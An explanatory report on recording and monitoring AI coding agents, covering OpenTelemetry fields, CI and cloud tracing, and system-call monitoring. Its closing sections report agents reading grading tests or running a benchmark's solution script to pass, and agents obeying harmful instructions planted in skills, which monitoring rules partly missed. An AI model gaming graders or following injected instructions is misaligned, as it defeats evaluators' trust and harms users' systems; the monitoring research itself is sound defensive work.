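OpenTelemetry publishes its own semantic conventions, which define what each field is called and what its value means, so that programs that follow them produce comparable data. The field names for generative AI start with `gen_ai`. The operation names in Copilot's trace, such as `chat` and `execute_tool`, come from these conventions. Other fields hold the model, the tool's name, the tool call's identifier and the token counts.

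In early 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions "Development", which comes before "Stable". Names can change between versions at that stage, so a program that follows last year's version may use different names from one that follows this year's.

They work best for calls to models. AgentSight, which records agents from outside the harness, can export the model calls it captures as standard `gen_ai` spans for any agent, including agents with no telemetry of their own. A shell command fits less well. For the `pytest` run, a harness that follows the conventions emits an `execute_tool` span with the tool's name. If content capture is on, the span also has the tool's arguments and result. The command is somewhere inside the arguments, in whatever structure that harness uses. As of early 2026 the generative-AI conventions had no separate field for:

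- the command or its exit code
- the path of an edited file
- the number of lines that an edit added or removed
- who or what approved the action

OpenTelemetry has general fields, such as `process.command_line`, `process.exit.code` and `file.path`, that a tool could reuse for some of an agent's actions. However, those fields were meant for real processes and files, and a search on `process.command_line` would then mix commands that an agent requested with running processes that a monitoring program detected.

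Beacon fills the gap with its own event names. D'Souza says it is "significantly extending" the OpenTelemetry standard, and events such as `file.modified` and `approval.allowed` are presumably part of that extension. Other tools don't have to adopt these names. Agentmetry, another recorder for coding agents, has its own JSON format and can also convert events to the formats of Elastic and other products. A security team that changes tools may therefore have to rewrite its searches, even though both tools are advertised as using a common format.

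OpenTelemetry comes from performance monitoring, which Kovrr's *what opentelemetry can and cannot tell you about your ai agents* traces back to Dapper, a Google system described in 2010 that kept one trace in every 1,024. That is enough to find a slow service, because the slowness will show up again in later samples, but it would probably miss the record of who authorised a deployment that happened only once. At that rate, a company that ran 1,024 agent sessions in a day would keep about one of them. Kovrr sells risk-management software and has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. Before sending agent records through an existing company collector, it is worth checking whether the collector samples them.

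Google's Gemini CLI also exports telemetry. Kovrr reports capturing it with an OpenTelemetry collector, along with telemetry from Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot CLI and Cowork.

### The same name for two different numbers

Even a field that every agent reports can go wrong in translation. Token counts are the clearest example, because "input tokens" has two meanings.

An agent sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. To avoid processing all of it each time, the model's provider stores the processed form of the earlier part, which is called caching. Take a model request with these illustrative numbers:

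| Kind of input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| New input, not cached | 2,000 |
| Read from the cache | 90,000 |
| Written to the cache | 5,000 |
| Total | 97,000 |

OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` as all of the input, including the cached part, so the correct value is 97,000. Claude Code's `input_tokens` field contains only the uncached part, 2,000, and it reports the cache figures separately. A tool that copied Claude Code's field directly into OpenTelemetry's would understate the input by a factor of almost 50.

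The error distorts comparisons between agents. OpenAI's interface includes cached tokens in its input count, so a Codex session with a similar pattern could show up as 97,000 input tokens next to Claude Code's 2,000. A manager looking at the dashboard would conclude that Codex used far more input for the same work.

A tool can also make the opposite mistake. Because Claude Code reports the three numbers separately, the tool might add them together for every agent. If a source's total already includes the cached tokens, this counts them twice and gives 97,000 + 90,000 + 5,000 = 192,000.

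Neither 2,000 nor 97,000 is enough to work out the cost. If a token read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and a token written to it costs 1.25 times the normal price, the ratios Anthropic has used, the request costs as much as 2,000 + 9,000 + 6,250 = 17,250 tokens at the normal price. Charging all 97,000 at the full price would overstate the cost by a factor of 5.6, and charging only the 2,000 would understate it by a factor of 8.6. A schema meant to support billing has to keep all three token counts and record which definition the source used.

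### Other tools that do similar work

OpenLIT and Langfuse both started as tools for people who build their own applications on language models. OpenLIT has separate record types for a session, a model turn, a tool call, an edit decision and a shell request. Because edit decisions have their own type, users can count how many of an agent's proposed edits developers accept or reject. "Shell request" is also a more accurate name than `command.executed`, since an agent can request a command that never runs.

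OpenLIT also merges the duplicate records that appear when a company collects the same events through more than one channel. If Claude Code's export and a logging hook were both active during the failing-test session, the six tool calls would produce twelve records, doubling the command count. Claude Code gives both channels the same `tool_use_id`, so a telemetry tool can match the two copies exactly. Without a shared identifier, it has to compare times and contents, which is riskier. A loose match could merge the session's two `pytest` runs, which have identical commands, and lose the record of either the failure or the pass.

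Langfuse arranges an agent's work as a trace made of nested steps. Its integration for Claude Code uses a hook that runs when the agent finishes responding, reads the transcript and sends the new part to Langfuse. Langfuse therefore gets the full text of the session without using any of Claude Code's telemetry settings. But an update to Claude Code could break this integration, or any other program that reads the transcripts.

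ai-observer is aimed at a single developer. It's one program with a built-in database, and it receives OpenTelemetry data from Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It can also import old session files, so its charts can cover work from before it was installed. LoongSuite Pilot is Alibaba's entry in this field and belongs to LoongSuite, the company's family of open-source monitoring tools.

Trove is the closest to Beacon in design. It finds 17 kinds of agent on the machine, and the developer switches on telemetry for each with one click. Its collector listens only on the local machine and forwards data to a single address that the user chooses. Trove edits each agent's configuration file and can later restore the original exactly.

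Agentmetry relies on hooks from nine agents. It can also wrap a local MCP server, sitting between the harness and the server and recording what passes between them. This gives it a second record of MCP calls that doesn't depend on the agent's hooks.

| Tool | Channel | Schema | Storage | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Beacon | OpenTelemetry, hooks, plugins | own event names, extending OpenTelemetry | JSON file on the machine, optional forwarding | MIT |
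| OpenLIT | several paths, with duplicates merged | five record types for coding agents | ClickHouse database | Apache 2.0 |
| ai-observer | OpenTelemetry, imported session files | mostly the agents' own fields | DuckDB, built in | MIT |
| Langfuse | OpenTelemetry, its own code libraries, a transcript hook | nested steps in a trace | PostgreSQL and ClickHouse | MIT, except enterprise features |
| Trove | OpenTelemetry | a shared schema of its own | wherever the user forwards it | MIT |

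The choice of tool depends mostly on who will read the records. Beacon's log of separate events suits a security team that already searches a SIEM. Langfuse suits a developer who wants to follow one session from the prompt to the final message. ai-observer takes the least effort to run, but anyone who uses it to compare agents has to know how the agents' fields differ.

### Was Beacon the first?

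According to Asymptote Labs, no open-source project before Beacon offered telemetry for AI agents across laptops, CI and the cloud. D'Souza was more cautious, telling Help Net Security that the company believes it is the first to do this "in a comprehensive way".

The claim is wrong if taken broadly. Langfuse has been open source since 2023, and someone who built an agent could send its traces to Langfuse from a laptop, a CI job or a server. AgentSight was recording coding agents on local machines in 2025, before Beacon existed.

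It could be true, more narrowly, that Beacon was the first program to set up telemetry for many ready-made agents on developer machines, in CI pipelines and in the cloud, and to put the results into one schema. Trove and Agentmetry don't refute this, because both are, by their own descriptions, tools for the developer's own machine. Perplexity has also released an open-source tool for observing agents. McRee (2026) covered it in *numbat* in September, four months after Beacon's launch.

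However, Beacon didn't fit the narrower description at launch either. D'Souza introduced it in May as telemetry for endpoints, meaning users' own machines. His follow-up a few weeks later listed CI jobs and hosted environments as future directions. The claim therefore applies to a later version, and it comes from the company itself. For someone choosing a tool, it matters more that several projects now do most of the same job.

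### Funding, memory and a hosted option

On 20 October 2026, Asymptote Labs announced $5.5 million in seed funding led by Tower Research Ventures, the investment arm of a trading firm. D'Souza confirmed the amount and the investors in an AlleyWatch interview, *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M to Show Security Teams What Their AI Agents* (2026). The company told Stanciuc that security teams use its tools in production, but it named no customers. The only organisation it named was Tower, an investor whose security team is testing Beacon.

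Beacon is free and records what agents do. A paid platform built on it can block an action before it happens. A company that adopts Beacon and later wants to block actions will have to buy the platform or build its own.

The project's description has also changed. In July, SourcePulse, a site that summarises GitHub projects, listed Beacon as "unified telemetry for AI agents across environments". By mid-November, Trendshift's *Asymptote-Labs/agent-beacon*, a page of statistics about the repository, described it as a "self-improving memory layer for AI agents". In the AlleyWatch interview, D'Souza also mentioned carrying lessons from one coding session to the next. If one agent works out why the invoice total is a cent short, for example, Beacon is meant to save the explanation so that another agent can look it up later.

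People usually search a security log after the fact, and a misleading entry wastes their time. If agents take instructions from lessons drawn from the log, a misleading entry can change what they do next. An attacker who got text into one session might be able to influence later sessions in other agents. A user's post quoted on Trendshift says that, according to the project's README, someone has to review the saved knowledge before agents can use it. That would help if the reviewers read it carefully.

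There is less evidence that Beacon uses a hosted service by default. The same post, from 22 October, says that the installation wizard preselects Beacon Cloud and that users must choose "Local" to keep everything on their own machine. No announcement from Asymptote Labs confirms this. Daily Dose of DS had written only weeks earlier that Beacon had no backend and needed no account, so either the product changed or the post is mistaken. Anyone installing a version from October 2026 or later should check which option the wizard has selected, because it determines whether prompts and commands leave their machine.

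### What open source settles

A company that uses an open-source collector can read the code that handles its developers' prompts and run the collector on its own machines. It can check that Beacon's dashboard is closed to the network and see which Claude Code settings the installer changes, whereas with a closed product it would have to rely on the vendor's statements about both.

Such a check doesn't stay valid for long. Trendshift counted 660 merged changes to Beacon in the 61 days to 15 November, or about 11 a day, and the project lists six contributors. A security team that reviewed the code in September and kept updating was running quite different code by November. The team could instead build a reviewed version from source and stay on it, and the MIT licence would let it maintain its own copy if it disliked the project's new direction. But the agents keep changing too, so a collector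 that stayed on one version would gradually stop matching their records.

Even with an open-source collector, outsiders can't read the code in Claude Code or Cursor that decides when to emit an event and what to put in it, because both products are closed source. OpenAI publishes the source of Codex CLI, so someone who doubts a `codex.tool_decision` event can look up how Codex produces it. For Claude Code, they could read all of Beacon's code and learn exactly how it translates a `tool_decision` event, but still not know which check in Claude Code had refused the command.

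## How are agents recorded in CI jobs and cloud environments?

Suppose the billing test fails in a CI job instead of on the developer's laptop, and the pipeline starts an agent with `claude -p "fix the failing test"`. The `-p` flag runs Claude Code without an interactive session. The agent makes the same six tool calls as before, but nobody is there to answer permission prompts. It uses the job's credentials, and the CI service deletes the machine a few minutes later.

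Docker describes an agent that runs a Java test suite on a GitHub-hosted Ubuntu machine, finds a planted bug, fixes it and opens a draft pull request. In OpenAI's *Build a GitHub issue investigation agent*, a webhook (an automatic message from one service to another) starts the agent when something happens on GitHub. Each issue gets its own sandbox, which disappears when the investigation ends.

A developer at a terminal can watch the agent's output as it works. TechNickAI's *Observability for Claude Code* (2025), a small open-source wrapper, added tracing because people who ran Claude Code in CI couldn't see which tools it had called or why it had failed.

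### Approval without a person

Whoever runs the pipeline has to set permissions before the job starts, using allow rules, a permission mode, a hook or the classifier in auto mode. Most of the six `tool_decision` events would then have the source `config` or `hook`. The source `user_permanent` can also appear with nobody present, because it can come from a saved rule.

If a person approved the agent's use of `git commit`, they probably did so weeks before the job ran, when they reviewed the file that defines it. The evidence is in that file's Git history, so an investigator needs to know which version of the file the job used.

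A hook can also defer a tool call so that someone can decide later whether to allow it. According to Anthropic, when a person resumes the session and the tool runs, its spans join the trace of the turn that deferred it. An approval given the next morning would therefore appear in the same trace as the original request. But the CI machine is gone by then, so this works only if the job saved the session somewhere else.

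### One trace from the pipeline to the test

A CI job runs many programs, and their records stay separate unless they share an identifier. Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines one. Programs can pass it to each other in an environment variable, here with invented values:

```
TRACEPARENT=00-5f1c0a9e7b3d4c62a8e0f9b1d2c3e4a5-3c9d27e1a04b86f5-01
```

The long number identifies the trace, and the shorter one after it identifies the span that was open when the pipeline started the agent. The `00` is the version of the format, and `01` marks the trace as one to record. For the billing job, the variable would work as follows:

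1. The pipeline opens a span for the job and puts its identity in `TRACEPARENT`.
2. `claude -p` reads the variable and makes its own `claude_code.interaction` span a child of the job's span.
3. When the agent runs `pytest`, Claude Code gives that command a new `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the `claude_code.tool.execution` span.
4. If the test program supports OpenTelemetry, it reads the new value and adds its spans underneath.

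The result is a single tree:

```
billing-tests job                          (from the pipeline)
└── claude_code.interaction                (from Claude Code)
    ├── claude_code.llm_request
    ├── claude_code.tool                   (Bash)
    │   └── claude_code.tool.execution
    │       └── test session               (from the test program)
    │           └── test_invoice
    └── ...
```

If the job is slow, this tree shows whether the model or the tests caused the delay. An investigator can also follow it from the job to the agent's commands without comparing timestamps.

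The last step is the most likely to fail. An ordinary `pytest` installation emits no spans, so the team has to add OpenTelemetry support. Claude Code doesn't pass its `OTEL_*` variables to the commands it runs, so the test program receives the trace's identity but not the collector's address. Anthropic recommends setting the address in the command itself, but the model writes the command in this job, so putting the address in the test program's configuration would be more reliable.

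A gateway can also break the link between the agent and its tests. When `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points to a company's own proxy, Claude Code by default stops sending trace context with its model requests, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. It also stops passing the trace context variable to shell commands. A company that adds a gateway to get better records would therefore lose the link unless it sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

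Step 2 also applies to log events. In a `-p` session with `TRACEPARENT` set, each event has the trace's identifier even if trace export is off. This is useful while Claude Code's traces are in beta, since a team can collect only log events and still match them to the job. According to Anthropic's guide for programs that run the agent, events that Claude Code emitted outside an active span lacked the identifier before version 2.1.212.

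Interactive sessions ignore an incoming `TRACEPARENT` because the value may be there by accident. For example, a container might start under a trace and leave the variable set. If Claude Code used that value when a developer opened it three hours later, all her prompts would appear as children of a start-up task that had long since finished. A program that starts `claude -p` is more likely to have passed the value on purpose, although a script can also inherit an old one. If the developer reproduces the billing failure by hand in an interactive session inside the CI container, her session will form a separate trace.

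GitHub's Copilot SDK can also pass trace context, but it puts it in the messages between the calling program and the agent. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes this as an advanced feature that most users don't need. It matters mainly to people whose own programs already emit spans.

### Before the machine disappears

Claude Code tries to send its remaining telemetry when it exits normally, but waits only briefly for the collector to respond. This matters more for short jobs. If the billing job takes 40 seconds, it ends before the first scheduled metrics export, so all its token and cost figures depend on that final attempt, although most log events and spans should already have arrived.

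If the CI service cancels the job or the job hits its time limit, there may be no final attempt. The database could also contain finished tool spans without the `claude_code.interaction` span that connects them to the job. Programs normally export a span only after it ends, and this one ends when the whole turn does. Log events are less affected because Claude Code emits each one as the event happens.

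Anthropic suggests shorter export intervals for short tasks. From version 2.1.179, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` makes Claude Code report failed exports on standard error, which a CI service would normally save in the job's log. Without this setting, a wrong collector address could go unnoticed until someone needed the records.

In CI, the transcript disappears with the machine, so the pipeline needs a separate step that copies it to the CI service as an artifact, a file that the service keeps after the job ends. That step should run even when the agent fails, since people are most likely to want the transcripts of failed runs.

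Full model requests and responses can also be lost if the pipeline saves them to files. With `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=file:<dir>`, Claude Code writes them untruncated to that directory, and its log events contain only the path to each file. If nobody copies the directory before the environment is deleted, the paths in the company's log database will point to files that no longer exist.

Beacon's default log, `~/.beacon/runtime.jsonl`, would also be lost. A pipeline could save it as an artifact, but events would survive a sudden crash only if Beacon forwarded them during the job. cicd-sensor, which monitors GitHub-hosted CI machines, saves a report as a job artifact and can also send its logs off the machine. Using both methods makes sense because a network failure can stop the export, and a job that ends before the upload step usually leaves no artifact.

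### What GitHub saves from a run

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in GitHub's own CI service, does much of this automatically. It began exporting traces in version 0.67.0, released on 5 April 2026. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), each job emits one span for its setup and another for its conclusion, and all the jobs in a run share a trace identifier created by the first job. A team turns on the export with a few lines at the top of the workflow file. The example in GitHub's *OpenTelemetry* takes the collector's address and access token from the repository's secrets, so neither appears in the file.

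After a run, several artifacts remain. GitHub's *Artifacts* lists them, and these are the most useful for reconstructing an agent's work:

| Artifact | Main contents |
|---|---|
| `activation` | the prompt and the agent's configuration |
| `agent` | the agent's logs and its final output |
| `firewall-audit-logs` | allowed and blocked domains, the network policy, tokens per model request |
| `usage` | totals, plus the name, size, duration and outcome of each MCP call |
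| `agent-output-fallback` | a small copy of the agent's output |

The workflow uses the fallback copy when the larger `agent` upload fails or times out. The copy holds what the agent produced, but not its execution logs. If the billing agent's main upload failed, the proposed fix would still be available, but the record of how the agent arrived at it might be lost.

Token figures for individual requests are only in the `firewall-audit-logs` artifact, but GitHub warns that people look for them in the `agent` artifact. An automated report that looks for them there finds no data and shows no error.

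The `agent` artifact also includes `otel.jsonl`, a file that contains spans only from the workflow's own helper programs. Copilot CLI sends its spans directly to the collector, and GitHub tells users to find them there by the run's identifier, `github.run_id`. The file could therefore look complete even if none of Copilot's spans reached the collector. Teams can add spans from their own tools by passing the trace's identifier and the parent span to a helper function from GitHub's *Emitting Custom OTLP Attributes*.

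Artifacts are enough to investigate one failed run. They work less well for finding out which agents have contacted a certain domain since June, because someone would have to download and search the artifacts from every run. GitHub recommends exporting telemetry once a team needs to keep records longer or compare runs, partly because repeated downloads use up the limit on requests to GitHub.

### Sessions on the vendor's machines

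A developer can also start the billing fix in a Claude Code cloud session and close her laptop. These sessions run on Anthropic's machines by default, or on an organisation's machines if an administrator sends them there. A settings file on her laptop does not affect their telemetry.

It might seem natural to put the telemetry settings in the repository, since the session clones it. Claude Code ignores export settings there, because otherwise anyone who could change the repository could send the records to a collector of their own. For sessions on Anthropic's machines, there are two places that work:

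- **Server-managed settings**, which Claude Code fetches from Anthropic when it starts. These apply to the organisation's laptops as well as most cloud sessions.
- **The cloud environment's variables**, which apply only to sessions in that environment.

An environment can have a setup script, but variables set in it don't reach Claude Code, because the script finishes before Claude Code starts and its variables end with it.

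The session must also be able to reach the collector. Claude Code sends telemetry through the session's own network, so an administrator may have to add the collector's domain to the environment's allowlist. Server-managed settings can't make this change. A company that turns on telemetry centrally could therefore receive events from every laptop and assume the setup works, while its cloud sessions silently drop theirs.

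The collector's address can cause a similar problem. If an administrator put Beacon's local address, `127.0.0.1:4317`, in the server-managed settings, cloud sessions would try to send telemetry to a collector on Anthropic's machine, which probably isn't running one.

Many collectors require an access token. Anyone who can use a cloud environment can read its variables, so Anthropic advises against storing the token in them. A user with the token could send false events to the collector, or read its data if the token allows it. Cloud environments can also hold network secrets, but these are never added to Claude Code's telemetry requests.

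Anthropic's solution is to put both the collector address and the token in server-managed settings. Claude Code then removes any collector address a developer has set elsewhere, so nobody can redirect the token to their own server.

This doesn't work for Claude Tag, which lets people in a Slack channel give Claude tasks by tagging it. Claude Tag's channel sessions don't receive server-managed settings, so their telemetry has to be configured through the environment's variables, which aren't a safe place for a token. A company that wants these records seems to need a collector that accepts data without a token, and would have to restrict access to it another way.

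GitHub's repository secrets avoid part of this problem, because users can't read a secret's value back from the settings page. But Copilot CLI inherits the collector's token as an environment variable when it runs in an agentic workflow. If the CLI passed its environment to shell commands, an agent that ran `env` would print the token. Claude Code doesn't pass on `OTEL_*` variables, which is inconvenient for tracing but prevents this leak.

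### Who asked for the change?

On a laptop, the developer who typed the prompt usually also holds the account and approves the commands. In CI, one person may have written the workflow, another may have pushed the commit that triggered it, and the agent may use an API key that belongs to neither.

| How the agent runs | Identity in Claude Code's telemetry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| developer signed in with a Claude account | the developer's account and email | nothing, if she started the session herself |
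| CI job with an API key, Amazon Bedrock or a similar service | an installation and a session | the job and any person behind it |
| company's own application serving many users | the application's credential | the user who made the request |
| Claude Tag channel session | the organisation's shared identity | the person who tagged Claude |

The installation identifier is less useful in CI than on a laptop. Each job starts on a new machine, so Claude Code presumably creates a new identifier each time, unless the machine's image already contains one. Two runs of the same job could look like two unrelated users.

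The pipeline can add the missing details through `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`. For the billing job, with invented names, this could be:

```
OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES=ci.run=48213,ci.workflow=fix-tests,ci.trigger=push,ci.actor=mlopez
```

Claude Code attaches these values to every metric and event. If the workflow's name contained a space, as in `fix tests`, Claude Code would copy none of the four values onto the events and would report no error. The pipeline should therefore encode values that people can choose freely, such as branch names and workflow titles. The run number also creates a new series of metrics for every job, so a company that runs many jobs may prefer to keep these labels off its metrics.

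The accuracy of the labels depends on the pipeline that sets them. `ci.actor` might contain the name of the person who pushed the commit, who may not have known that a failing test would start an agent. A nightly job may have no such person. In OpenAI's example, the closest equivalent would be the person who opened the issue, who could be a stranger if the repository is public. Recording the trigger, the workflow's version and the credential in separate fields would be safer than putting one name in a "user" field.

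An application that serves many people can set the labels separately for each request. Claude Tag sessions are harder to label individually, because an environment's variables are the same for every session in it. If an administrator pins an environment to one channel, a label can identify the channel but not the person. To find the person, an investigator could look up the session's transcript using `ccr.session.id`, which Claude Code adds to telemetry from cloud sessions. If the transcript doesn't identify the person, the messages in the Slack channel may.

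Anthropic offers no long-lived token for CI jobs that start cloud sessions. A login expires after 30 days, so someone has to sign in again every month. The telemetry may then attribute every session the job starts to that person, including sessions that a colleague's commit triggered.

From version 2.1.310, events from a subagent have an `agent_id`, and a `parent_agent_id` if another subagent started it. When several agents work in one session, an analyst can use these IDs to trace an edit back through the subagents to the main session, then use the job's labels to find out why the session ran.

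### How other products compare

GitHub's telemetry settings for Copilot, which administrators can enforce, apply to users' Copilot clients, such as VS Code. They may not cover an agent that GitHub runs on its own machines. Agentic workflows have the separate configuration described above.

Docker's *Running Agents Headless & in CI* describes an `--exec` mode for Docker Agent that writes the agent's output to the terminal and can format it as structured data. In a CI job, that output becomes part of the job's log, so no collector is needed to keep it. However, anyone who can read the log can also read whatever the agent printed.

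OpenAI's example leaves more of the recording to the developer. The agent posts its findings as a comment on the issue, and the comment remains after the sandbox is gone. The comment is the model's own account of what it did, so a team that also wants the commands and test output has to save them before the sandbox disappears.

Beacon's support for CI and cloud environments is newer than its support for laptops. In June 2026, D'Souza said one of Beacon's aims was to preserve telemetry "even after the runtime disappears." Help Net Security reported that the public version already supported CI and cloud agents, and by July SourcePulse listed Devin and Copilot CLI among the supported agents. SourcePulse also listed Amazon's and Google's file storage as destinations for the telemetry, which would suit short-lived machines, but noted that Beacon sent nothing off the machine by default.

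Beacon can run and install hooks on a company's own CI machines, but not on machines that only the vendor controls. For a hosted agent, it therefore depends on the telemetry the vendor allows to leave those machines. If Anthropic's allowlist blocks the collector, Beacon receives no telemetry to translate.

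## What does recording at the operating-system level add?

A harness logs a shell command as one action, however much the command does. In a harmless example from *AgentSpy*, a coding agent has to find the invented entries in a bibliography. At one step it runs a few lines of Python that look up titles in Crossref, a public register of scholarly publications. The transcript contains this step as a single action with its output, while the system-level record shows 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles.

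The agent probably sent Crossref fewer than 35 queries. Most of the connection counts for this task are multiples of five, so one lookup probably causes five connection calls, perhaps because the program tries several network addresses. A system-level record has more detail than the transcript, but someone still has to interpret it.

Two steps later, the agent ran a script for searching Google Scholar. The transcript again contains one command, followed by an error message. The system-level record shows that the script read its own file but contacted no host, so it never sent the search.

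### System calls, audit rules and eBPF

To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat` opens a file and `connect` opens a network connection. A monitor that records these calls covers every program the agent starts, whether or not the harness reports it.

For the first `pytest` run in the failing-test session, a much shortened record might look like this, with invented values:

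```
process   call     target                     detail
4127      execve   pytest                     program started
4127      openat   test_invoice.py            for reading
4127      openat   invoice.py                 for reading
4127      openat   .pytest_cache/lastfailed   for writing
4127      exit                                code 1
```

A real record would also include the many library files that Python opens when it starts. The record shows which project files the test program opened, but not the printed message that the test expected 10.00 and got 9.99, so it can't replace the transcript.

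Linux has long had an audit subsystem for this purpose. An administrator loads rules, the kernel compares each system call with them, and a background program writes the matching records to disk, as *auditd(8)* explains. This rule records every program start by anyone who logged in as user 1001:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F auid=1001 -k agent
```

If the developer and her agent share that account, the rule also records her commands. AgentSpy gives the agent a separate user account, which makes its actions easy to pick out.

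Audit rules have built-in gaps. According to *auditctl(8)*, rules about file access leave out the calls that read and write data, because these would overwhelm the logs, and check how a program opened the file instead. An audit log can therefore show that a program opened `invoice.py` for writing, but not what it wrote, or whether it wrote anything. Programs can also submit file operations through the io_uring interface without making a system call for each one, and these operations need their own rules. If records arrive faster than the background program can save them, the kernel's queue overflows and the kernel discards some. The kernel counts the lost records, so an administrator can tell that records are missing.

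eBPF is a newer and more flexible method. It lets an administrator load a small program into the running kernel and attach it to a particular point, such as a system call. The program then runs each time the kernel reaches that point. eBPF can also attach to a function inside an ordinary application, which some of the tools below use to read an agent's conversation with its model.

Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, a verifier checks that the program will finish and stay within its own memory. *eBPF Documentation* notes that the verifier checks only whether a program is safe to run, not what it is for. A program that spied on the user could therefore pass the check.

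For recording agents, eBPF has two advantages over audit rules. An eBPF program can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel, before they reach the log. It can also store information in tables called maps and look it up when a later event occurs, so it can keep a list of the agent's processes and follow only those.

### How AgentSpy compares runs

*AgentSpy*, published in October 2026, runs each agent in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with a full Ubuntu system that starts from the same state every time. Recording begins after set-up and stops before the system collects results. The Linux audit subsystem records system calls, except frequent ones whose log entries wouldn't name a file, a program or a host. Zeek, a network monitor, supplies the names of the hosts behind the addresses.

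The tasks come from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks in fields such as software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. Each task has tests that check whether the agent solved it, and at least one skill, which is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference documents that developers provide to guide the agent. Ten tasks did not run in the virtual machine, which left 77. AgentSpy ran each remaining task three times with each of three models: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and two models with downloadable weights, deepseek-v4-flash and glm-5.3-flash. All three models ran in Codex, so that differences in behaviour would come from the model rather than the harness.

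AgentSpy reduces each run to a list of the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. These form a star graph, in which each item connects only to a central point representing the run. The graph leaves out which process did what and the order of events, so it can't show, for example, whether the agent read a password file before or after it contacted an unknown host. Leaving out processes makes runs easy to compare, because process numbers change from run to run, while a file such as `invoice.py` keeps its name.

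To compare two runs, AgentSpy turns the counts into proportions. If 145 of a run's 175 connections went to Crossref, Crossref's proportion is 145/175. It then calculates a weighted Jaccard similarity for each type of resource:

$$J=\frac{\min(x_1,y_1)+\min(x_2,y_2)+\dots}{\max(x_1,y_1)+\max(x_2,y_2)+\dots}$$

Here *x*₁ is the first resource's proportion in one run and *y*₁ is its proportion in the other, and so on for every command, file or host that either run used. A resource missing from a run has a proportion of 0 in that run. The result is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had no resources in common.

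Two of the runs on the bibliography task contacted these hosts:

| Host | Run 1 | Run 2 | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 | 125 | 145 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 175 | 175 | 155 | 195 |

Both runs made 175 connections, so the similarity for connections is 155 / 195 ≈ 0.79 whether it is calculated from counts or proportions. The similarity is 0.67 for commands and 0.69 for files, so the average of the three for this pair of runs is 0.72.

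The third run differed from the other two, with a command similarity of only 0.36 to each. After Crossref returned no exact match for three suspicious entries, the agent searched Bing and DuckDuckGo with a download program that neither of the other runs had used. All three runs passed all nine tests, so the test results did not reveal the difference.

To check the measure, the researchers paired each task with the task whose skill documents differed most from its own, then replaced one or two of the task's three runs with runs of the other task. Runs in single-task sets were more similar to each other than runs in mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. With gpt-5.6-terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for single-task sets and 0.30 for mixed sets.

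This is a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the least similar one available. The result suggests that the star graph captures what kind of work an agent did. It doesn't show that the similarity score would pick out a run where the agent did the right work but also something odd. The researchers read the reports themselves to look for such runs.

### What passing runs concealed

The researchers kept only the cases in which a model passed every test in all three runs of a task. This left 88 combinations of task and model. Two of them independently read AgentSpy's report on each and flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour in question. They agreed on about 98% of the labels. *AgentSpy* gives these results:

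| | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-flash | glm-5.3-flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations examined | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
| Activity unrelated to the task | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 (18%) |
| Reading the grading files (also counted above) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| Result reached without the guidance | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 (17%) |

The overall percentages combine results from models that differed widely. The rate of unrelated activity was 41% for deepseek-v4-flash but 5% for gpt-5.6-terra. Each model passed a different set of tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

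The most serious finding concerns the grading files. In six combinations, all with deepseek-v4-flash, the agent read the tests that would grade its work, and in at least one run it did so before writing its solution. In two, it ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer. A pass obtained this way is weak evidence that the agent can do the task.

The label "unrelated activity" is more debatable. Eight of the 16 flagged combinations involved network access that nobody had requested, including the DuckDuckGo search in the bibliography task. The agent was looking for evidence about the references it had to check, which many people would call related. The 18% figure therefore depends on a strict reading of the task.

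Ignoring the guidance isn't necessarily bad either, since an agent may know a better method, but in the bibliography task glm-5.3-flash used a worse one. The skill's instructions were to check each reference by its DOI, an identifier unique to one publication. The agent searched for titles instead. Three entries had odd-looking DOIs and no search had confirmed them, so it concluded that they were invented. It was right, but a real paper with an unusual DOI and a poorly indexed title would have failed the same check.

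### Rules that look for forbidden actions

In a separate experiment, *AgentSpy* applied fixed security rules to system calls, using an open-source eBPF monitor called Falco. The rules cover four kinds of action:

- reading passwords, keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- contacting hosts that aren't on a list of allowed ones

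Each rule is checked against a single system call, so an alert can include the call and the process that made it without a model having to interpret the run.

The test cases came from Skill-Inject, a benchmark in which a skill contains a planted instruction to run a harmful script. The researchers chose one case from each of five categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each case five times with the planted instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all, using Codex with gpt-5.1-codex-max.

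The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction, and the rules caught 14 of them. They caught every instance in four categories but none in the fifth, backdoors. In the backdoor runs, the script changed the project's Git settings in a way that would cause harm only if the agent later took a further step, which it never did. No rule matched because the change was inside the workspace, where the agent may write, and caused no network traffic. A rule for such changes would have caught it, but would also flag the many projects that change these settings for good reasons.

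There were no false alarms in the 50 runs, but only 32 of those runs were free of harmful behaviour, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per run. The missed backdoor is probably the more useful result. Rules about single system calls work well for actions that are always forbidden, but poorly for actions that are sometimes part of the job.

### System calls carry no intent

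When the researchers couldn't tell from AgentSpy's report what an agent had been trying to do, they read the agent's transcript, because system calls don't include the reasons for an action.

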